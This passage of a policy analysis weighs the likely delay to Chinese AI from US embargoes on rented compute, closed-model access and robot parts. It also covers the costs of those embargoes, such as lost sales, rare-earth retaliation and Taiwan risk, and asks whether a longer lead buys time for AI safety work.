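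Percentage gaps are even less informative, because they depend on how hard the tests are. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. On another Artificial Analysis index in late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, a difference of 28 per cent. Two models that can answer nearly every question get similar average scores even if one is more capable, and harder tests reveal the difference. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the preceding weeks, so its larger gap does not show that Chinese models have fallen much further behind since June.

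Tom's Hardware expects the lag, now three to six months, to grow to about nine. This is a journalist's projection from the reported delays, and no model has yet been released that could confirm it. Even if the gap widens, the cause will be hard to establish. American companies released several strong models in the autumn of 2026 while tightening their safeguards, and the chip rules changed in the same weeks. The measured lag reflects all of these changes together. Researchers would learn more by comparing developers such as Moonshot, which depended heavily on foreign data centres, with developers such as DeepSeek, which did not, before and after February 2027. Even that comparison would be rough, because there are only a few companies and they differ in many other ways.

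### Huawei and Chinese chips

The length of the delay depends on how much of the lost Nvidia supply Chinese chips can replace. Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia, but Nvidia supplies the whole world while Huawei sells mostly to Chinese customers. Comparing their total output therefore overstates the shortage that Chinese developers face.

Individual Huawei chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, the upcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2,000 trillion low-precision operations per second, against 35,000 trillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200 in comparable work, and it moves data to and from its memory about a fifth as fast. The gap is smaller with the older chips in data centres today. The Ascend's total processing performance is about 8,000, so a cluster of 67,500 would match, on paper, the 15,000 B200s that Tencent reportedly rents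 in Japan.

In September 2025 Huawei announced plans for two further generations of chips by the end of 2028, each with roughly twice the computing power of the last. That would be faster than Nvidia's past pace. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the computing power of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. But Huawei starts far behind, and its plans don't show how many working chips its factories can make without the best lithography machines.

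A large cluster must also work reliably for weeks. Training stalls when chips fail or wait for one another, and the software that coordinates them matters as much as the chips. Nvidia's customers have used its CUDA software for years, while DeepSeek is moving its programs to Huawei's open-source alternative, CANN. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs near the level of the leading Western developers. Chan thinks the real test is how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform, and expects the gap with American models to widen at first.

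Chan also expects the change to make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions in the long run, which is the strongest argument that a delay would be temporary. If Huawei gains customers and learns from their complaints, an embargo would widen the gap in 2027 but create a more capable competitor some years later. How long the embargo remains worthwhile depends on whether Chinese factories can raise their output, which allied controls on chipmaking machines affect more than any control on renting computing power.

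### Whether restrictions make Chinese developers more inventive

Opponents of controls often argue that scarcity has taught Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently. Their main example is DeepSeek, which trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. The American Action Forum takes DeepSeek's success as a sign that adaptation can offset a shortage of computing power. A single success cannot show what scarcity contributed, because DeepSeek might have built a better model with more chips, and even developers with plenty of chips want to save money on training.

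Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, tested a related claim with more data. They counted how often developers "forked" language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, meaning that they copied a project to use or change it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

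They also found that after the controls of October 2022, Chinese researchers shifted their attention, relative to others, towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them by changing only a small part of their parameters. Chinese companies released many more open-weight models in the same years. Alibaba released more than 100 from its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024.

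The American projects serve as a comparison group. The extra rise on the Chinese side shows the effect of the announcements only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is doubtful. Less than two months after the October 2022 controls, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made developers everywhere more interested in language models. OpenAI did not offer it in China, so Chinese developers had a separate reason to turn to models they could download. Chinese policy had also encouraged open-source software since 2015. Jin and colleagues report an association between the controls and the growth of open AI in China, without claiming to have proved that the controls caused it.

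Forks and research topics also show what developers were interested in, not how good the resulting models were or would have been with more chips. Jin and colleagues report that outside developers often improve on an official open-weight model by training it further, but that their advantage is greatest for small models and narrows as models get larger. Openness therefore helps to spread and refine AI more than it helps China's leading laboratories build their next flagship models.

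Chinese models have spread widely. They accounted for about three quarters of the text processed through the routing service OpenRouter in late November 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. OpenRouter's users are mostly price-conscious developers, so its figures are weak evidence of what the general public uses. The CNBC report also mentions broader indicators that favour American companies, including 81 per cent of AI app downloads in the third quarter.

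If controls did push Chinese companies towards open models, that is a drawback for an embargo's supporters even where the delay to Chinese AI is real. Foreign developers may still build on a Chinese laboratory's flagship model released six months late, because it is free. Supporters can reply that Chinese companies released open models partly to win users they could not otherwise reach, and would have done so under any American policy.

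### The delay from each kind of control

The three proposed embargoes would act on different stages of AI development, and the evidence for each differs in quality.

| Embargo | Stage it would affect | Likely delay to Chinese AI | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | Mostly pretraining | Two to six months overall; six months or more for Moonshot if it lost all foreign access | Licences, rentals below the threshold, data centres in the United States, Huawei chips |
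| Closed models and their outputs | Mostly post-training | Perhaps weeks to a few months per release; no good measurement exists | Other developers' open-weight models, and answers already collected |
| Robots and their parts | None directly | Close to none, except through equipment for chip factories | Chinese robot makers' own production |

The figure for closed models rests mainly on GLM-5.5, which was at least a month late. One anonymous person attributed the delay partly to distillation safeguards. American developers introduced those safeguards themselves and already refuse Chinese customers, so a government embargo would add restrictions only in the cases the companies miss. Chinese developers are still under considerable pressure to find other sources. According to HeadTopics, Anthropic reported in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected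 distillation campaigns. This suggests that the people behind the campaigns thought the answers were worth a lot of effort.

The cloud estimate assumes that Chinese developers can keep buying as many chips as before. If sales of Nvidia's H200 resumed, those chips could replace much of the rented capacity. An embargo on both chips and cloud computing would leave China with its existing chips, smuggled ones and its own production. Its computing power would grow more slowly than the frontier, and the gap would widen each year instead of settling at a few months.

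At the average pace since 2024, a six-month delay equals about seven points on Epoch AI's index, slightly less than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That difference matters when the better model can do a task that the other cannot, as the July hacking tests showed. It would give American developers only a modest head start for safety work, since they would lose all of it if they slowed down by six months.

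## What an embargo costs those who impose it

An embargo would lose companies money before anyone could measure how much it had slowed Chinese AI. Makers of chips and tools would lose sales at once, and other industries would suffer if China withheld minerals in return. Opponents also fear harms that would take years to appear, such as a stronger Chinese chip industry or a greater risk of war over Taiwan.

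### Lost sales and research budgets

Restricting a single chip cost Nvidia billions of dollars in 2025. When Washington began to require a licence for the H20 that April, the company expected to lose $5.5 billion, mainly on chips and materials that it had already made or ordered and could not easily sell elsewhere. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) cites this estimate in its case against the controls. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, because Nvidia reused some of the materials. Nvidia also reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. These lost sales came to about a tenth of what the company would otherwise have sold in those six months.

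ITIF argues that the American market alone is too small to pay for the research behind each new generation of chips. Technology companies help to fund ITIF and would gain from looser controls. Nvidia's research spending rose from $7.3 billion in the year to January 2023, when the first chip controls came in, to $12.9 billion two years later. The AI boom explains most of that growth, and spending might have grown faster with unrestricted sales to China. Nvidia spent about a tenth of its revenue on research in the later year, so at that rate $10.5 billion of lost sales would mean about $1 billion less for research.

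Economists writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2024 studied a wider group of American suppliers whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. Many also dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. The economists found no sign that the suppliers had replaced the lost business with sales at home or in friendly countries. They did not measure any gain in security.

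How much toolmakers lose depends on the rule. Applied Materials estimated in October 2025 that a new American rule extending restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies would cost it $600 million in sales over the following year, about 2 per cent of its total. ASML, which depends more heavily on China, would lose a larger share of its sales under the MATCH Act. The state-run Global Times accuses Washington of making European companies pay for an American campaign. ITIF supports the controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands share on the most advanced chipmaking tools, because it is "easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". It wants governments to compensate toolmakers by helping them sell more in friendly countries.

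A cloud embargo would mostly hurt companies that rent out computing power, many of which are not American. Tan (2026) reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years.

At the price of Tencent's deal in Japan, the computing power of one H100 costs about $35,000. Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, so the revenue at risk is roughly $42 billion over the life of the contracts, though probably less because older chips rent for less. Operators would lose the whole sum only if they found no other tenants. If they relet every chip for 7 per cent less, in line with the November fall in the B300's rental price, they would lose about $3 billion.

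According to Tan, supporters of an embargo reply that renting computing power to Chinese developers helps them match American models sooner and more cheaply, and so take customers from American AI companies. Nvidia argues instead that broad access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Both effects may be real, but they matter to different companies. Nvidia profits from every chip that a Chinese tenant uses, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the models the tenant trains.

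### Compliance costs and customers who leave

Cloud companies would have to do most of the customer checks, which Tan expects to raise their costs and reduce their revenue. A background check costs about the same for a customer renting ten chips as for one renting ten thousand, so the rules would burden small operators more than large ones.

If a government restricts only Chinese customers, cloud providers must identify those who hide behind shell companies and disguised internet addresses. Providers could avoid this by refusing all foreigners, as Anthropic in effect had to do in June 2026, but they would lose far more business. Tan suggests restricting access only to chips that already need an export licence, which would spare customers who use the cloud for storage or video streaming.

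Tan also warns that operators outside the United States may buy Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork. Few could do so soon, because Chinese chipmakers are severely short of AI chips to export. ITIF reported in 2025 that analysts expected Huawei's Ascend 910C to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 per cent of the cost. An operator that wants the best performance would still choose Nvidia, but the risk will grow if Huawei's output increases.

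Customers who leave may not return when the restrictions end. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) describes research on American companies that faced tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019. They took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier, and Mint expects that companies that have paid to switch will often keep the new supplier even when trade relations improve. The research concerns tariffs and American buyers, but a data-centre operator that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips would have a similar reason not to return to Nvidia.

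### Rare earths and the truce

China can retaliate because American and allied factories depend on its minerals and magnets. The table shows the main steps on each side since the end of 2024.

| Date | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | The Biden administration widens its chip controls | China bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States |
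| April 2025 | President Trump announces tariffs on most trading partners | China requires licences for seven rare earths |
| 29 September 2025 | BIS extends its Entity List restrictions to companies that listed firms own by half or more | |
| 9 October 2025 | Trump responds by threatening a 100 per cent tariff | China widens its rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | The United States suspends the subsidiary rule for a year and halves a tariff linked to fentanyl | China suspends the October controls and the minerals ban for about a year |
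| November 2026 | The United States extends tariff relief but issues its remote-access rule | China extends the two suspensions to 10 January and 27 January 2027 |

China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In 2024 it mined 60 per cent and refined 91 per cent of the world's rare earths used in magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Tan puts its share of magnet manufacturing at 93 per cent.

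The dispute harmed carmakers and their workers, though it was largely about other industries. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it was short of magnets, and Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan. Beijing's October controls would have gone further, claiming authority over certain foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, much as Washington claims authority over foreign tools that contain American chips.

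The subsidiary rule also affected the Netherlands. It would have covered Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, because a Chinese company on the Entity List owned it. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia at the end of September 2025, and China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory. *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on US chip companies* (Lowenkron, 2025) reports that the November agreement included steps to restart those shipments, which carmakers urgently needed.

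Retaliation can also undo the controls. When Washington suspended the subsidiary rule, it gave up a way to stop restricted Chinese companies from buying through firms they own. It had made a similar exchange in July 2025, when it lifted its restriction on chip-design software to get magnets. An allied embargo would be vulnerable in the same way, and Beijing could look for the member most anxious to restore its supplies.

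The truce has not fully restored the earlier trade. In November 2025 the White House said that China's new general licences would in effect remove the controls of April 2025. A year later Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that Chinese licensing requirements remained and that China still banned sales to American military users (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). According to The National, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Beijing in early November 2026 to honour its commitments "fully and immediately".

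Supporters of an embargo can point out that, as Tan notes, heavy American tariffs as well as technology controls prompted China's October measures. An allied embargo without new tariffs might therefore provoke a milder response. China's reaction to the remote-access rule is a small test of this. Its commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of the minerals ban. Six days later it announced its export licences for robots, though it justified them on military grounds.

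January will be a harder test. The main truce expires on 10 January 2027, 38 days before the deadline for data centres to get licences for their Chinese tenants. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. VOA quotes a commerce ministry spokesman as saying that China "reserves the right to take necessary measures". Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended* quotes the Beijing-based analyst Einar Tangen calling the two-month extension a "temporary sandbag". Trump and Xi Jinping are due to meet again in Miami in December.

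Supporters also argue that China's hold on minerals will weaken each time Beijing uses it, because buyers will pay for alternatives. Mint reports that American imports from China fell by about $130 billion in 2025 and that suppliers elsewhere replaced about two thirds of that. Those suppliers often charged more, and laptops from Southeast Asia cost 20 per cent more on average than Chinese ones. Magnets would be harder to replace, since factories outside China make only 7 per cent of them. Until those factories could make enough, the embargo's members would depend on stockpiles and on Beijing's willingness to sell.

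### China's draft controls on its own AI

China has also begun to restrict exports of AI technology that others want. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to ChinaTalk (2026), the draft, Announcement 48, would ban 14 of these exports and require licences for 26. Many concern AI, including the design of AI chips, memory chips, agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), training data and tools for detecting AI-generated content.

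Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export a large model's weights, source code, architecture or training methods if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on a public evaluation. The first threshold matches the one in the American AI Diffusion Rule. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model is thought to have reached it, since the largest used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters by October. The ranking test is much vaguer, because the ministries have not said whose rankings count and a top-ten place on one narrow measure might be enough.

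The ministries asked for comments for a month, but one requirement took effect at once. Companies must register an export of any of the 40 technologies before it happens, even if they have already begun it. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue that included this requirement. Exports include selling or licensing a technology abroad and transferring control of it to a foreign owner. The last would cover deals such as Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Beijing reversed that purchase after a security review.

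The draft would matter most to foreign users if it covered open-weight releases. It exempts technology that is already public, but does not make clear whether publishing a new model's weights is an export. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the interim system has not stopped such releases. If the final rules did, American start-ups that build on Chinese models would lose them, as would European companies that keep one as a backup in case Washington cuts off their access to an American model.

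Announcement 48 is a weaker example of retaliation than the rare-earth controls. According to ChinaTalk, Beijing is acting partly to protect intellectual property and partly to protect state security. Supporters of an embargo might welcome strict Chinese rules, which would slow the spread of Chinese models abroad. But Beijing could readily use the draft to answer an embargo on machine learning with one of its own.

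### Faster Chinese self-sufficiency

ITIF, an American think tank, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, agree that export controls speed up China's efforts to replace foreign chips. The controls guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. ITIF gives the example of Huawei's Ascend 910, which TSMC made in Taiwan in 2019. American restrictions forced Huawei to move production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making a slightly better version there.

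Supporters mainly reply that Beijing decided to replace foreign chips long before October 2022, and ITIF's own figures support them. China set up national chip investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The historian Chris Miller, whom ITIF cites, suggests that all levels of Chinese government together have probably spent the equivalent of the 2022 CHIPS Act, America's support programme for chipmakers, almost every year since 2014.

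A rough calculation with these funds suggests that the controls may explain little of the spending. The second fund was 47 per cent larger than the first. If the third had grown by the same proportion, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, so the controls might account for the remaining 44 billion yuan, or about $6 billion. This is weak evidence, because three funds are too few to establish a trend and American restrictions on Huawei began in the same year as the second fund.

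State money is not the only thing that has helped Chinese chipmakers. Chinese buyers had preferred Nvidia regardless of what their government wanted, until the controls took that choice away. Huawei then gained revenue, and engineers began to write software for its chips. Relaxing the controls may not reverse this, since Tan reports that Beijing has pushed Chinese technology companies to use domestic chips and responded coolly to Washington's offer of the H200. Opponents of the controls can answer that Beijing is doing this because it learned from them not to rely on American suppliers. If so, lifting the controls now would recover only part of the market.

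The three proposed embargoes would strengthen Chinese suppliers to different degrees. A ban on precision gears and screws would bring them the quickest gains, a ban on renting out cloud computing would help Huawei only as its output rises, and a ban on closed models would bring Chinese developers few new customers.

### Leverage that Washington can use only once

If the United States restricts China's access to cloud computing now, it will have less to threaten China with later. Tan, writing six months before BIS issued its remote-access rule, warned that the administration "can pull this lever only once".

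Tan also gives supporters' reply that controls can create leverage. If Chinese companies cannot rent the best chips, permission to buy slightly weaker ones becomes more valuable to Beijing. American officials have already traded controls for rare earths. On this view, the Remote Access Security Act would be useful even if BIS never issued a rule under it, because Beijing would have to account for the possibility of one.

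A government that uses an export control to bargain must be willing to lift it, whereas delaying Chinese AI requires keeping it in place. Allies will therefore want to know which purpose Washington is pursuing. If the Dutch government blocked ASML's sales to China and Washington then relaxed its own rules in return for Chinese magnets or soybean purchases, Dutch companies would have lost sales to help the United States get a trade deal.

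### Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. A war or blockade would probably stop that production, which would hurt China too if its companies depended on the chips. If an embargo had already cut them off, China would lose less, while its rivals would lose as much as before. Some opponents of export controls therefore fear that the controls remove a reason for China to keep the peace.

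The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues more broadly that treating AI as a race with one winner raises the risk of conflict between the United States and China, possibly over Taiwan. Supporters of an embargo can reply that Beijing's claim to the island is decades older than AI chips, and that China still relies on Taiwan for many ordinary chips. They also expect an embargo to weaken the Chinese forces that would fight such a war.

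Even a small effect on the risk of war could outweigh the commercial costs. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion. An embargo that raised the probability of such a war by 0.1 percentage points would therefore have an expected cost of $10 billion, about what Nvidia lost in H20 sales in half a year, and one that lowered it by the same amount would save as much. There is no good evidence of which effect is more likely, so neither supporters nor opponents of an embargo can base their argument on it.

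### Whether a longer lead buys time for safety

Some supporters accept these costs because they want more time to make AI safe. The most prominent is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was improving faster than developers could learn to control it, partly because AI systems now help to build their successors. He believes "even an extra year or two" spent making models reliably do what people intend could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He proposes that companies first admit independent evaluators, then coordinate with others in democratic countries, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian countries where possible.

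Competition with China limits how far Anthropic's CEO would slow AI development. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his view that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" to gain breathing room. He argues that if the United States and China were level, neither could risk being cautious. According to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, he had already proposed in February 2025 using export controls to keep a two-year lead and devoting part of that time to safeguards.

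In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeats that the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He claims that Americans can have "the best of both worlds" by combining regulation at home with controls abroad (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The controls would stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, block its remote access to data centres, and restrict distillation. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also backs the three export-control bills in the defence package.

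A cloud embargo would likely delay China by two to six months, at most half of the shorter period that Amodei wants. The delay is closer to the 60 to 90 days that he suggests a much stronger model should wait before it helps to build the next. Six months would cover two or three such waits, and two months would cover one at most. Anthropic has itself postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports Amodei's estimate that American companies lead their Chinese competitors by six to twelve months at best. A six-week postponement uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

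An embargo cannot make anyone use the extra time for safety. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks has said that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts". People who think this way would probably use a longer lead to go faster. Amodei therefore wants a federal law as well, but Stanton reports that AI bills have largely stalled in Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and one of the academics Stanton interviewed expects Trump to veto whatever they pass. The controls could easily take effect without the regulation meant to accompany them.

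Amodei's position also serves his company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Profile. Controls that hold back Chinese competitors would help protect that value. This is a reason to examine his claims closely, but it does not show that they are wrong.

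The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, gives an embargo less support than its title might suggest. The signatories want society to have "the option to buy time" and note that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone, but do not mention export controls. People could sign the letter whether they think an embargo would create room for caution or ruin the chance of cooperation.

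#### Whether the lead is already long enough

Some writers who want more caution think the United States can be more careful without a longer lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that a tenfold advantage in computing power amounted to a lead of one to two years, and that the effect of safety rules on the race was "so small that even the sign is uncertain". Thezvi supports the export-control bills but thinks the American lead already leaves more room for caution than Amodei says.

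ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains why a slowdown might shrink the American lead less than it seems. Chinese developers save time by following American ones, both by distilling their models and by buying training data once it is cheaper. If American companies held back each new model for six months, their Chinese rivals would have older models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

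The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. It expects this to produce a lead of about 13 months and calculates that distillation lets China recover half of that lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so on this estimate American developers would lose a little over three months of their lead each time they halved their computing power. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports similar figures from Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, who in July put the lead at six to nine months and said it might have been 12 to 18 without distillation.

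If these estimates are right, better protection against distillation could add about half a year to the lead, as much as the most optimistic figure for a cloud embargo. It would need little help from allies, and they would lose few sales. But the estimates rest on little evidence, and ChinaTalk says the effect of the newest safeguards remains uncertain.

#### Whether denial makes agreement harder

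Other critics think that any attempt to stay ahead defeats its purpose. In a LessWrong post about an earlier Amodei essay, Amadori argues that a coalition of democracies with a lead would still face pressure to cut corners, and that only worldwide limits on developing the most powerful AI would be safe. Supporters can answer that such limits are not an option. Amodei calls a global agreement to pause unlikely, and he said in 2025 that China had shown little interest in American safety proposals. By then the chip controls were more than two years old and may have contributed to that reluctance.

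Beijing treats export controls and safety proposals as parts of the same policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, which described Amodei's September essay as an attempt to curb Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from global governance. A Chinese official who believes this has little reason to accept an American safety standard, which might also keep China in second place.

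According to a summary by the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic, by contrast, argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI, and expected that closing the gaps in export controls could give them a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It thinks this lead would give them more leverage in safety talks with Chinese experts.

Past agreements suggest that a country can deny technology to a rival and still reach agreements with it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972 and another banning a class of nuclear missiles in 1987, while CoCom restricted computer sales to Moscow. In September 2026, four years into the chip controls, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. But a hotline limits neither country's AI, and the missile treaties did not require the Soviet Union to accept a permanent disadvantage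 in the weapons they covered.

An agreement to slow AI would require more of China, and the obvious thing to offer in return is relief from the controls. Amodei's promise not to relax them rules this out, at least at the start. Washington could instead offer to limit its own developers, but it would then give up part of the lead it had gained from the embargo.

Each government would also have to check that the other was keeping its promises, which means knowing roughly how much computing power the other has and how it is used. With the help of the data centres' owners, inspectors could count the chips that Chinese companies rent in Johor or Osaka. If an embargo moved that work to smuggled or Chinese-made chips inside China, inspectors would need Beijing's permission to count them.
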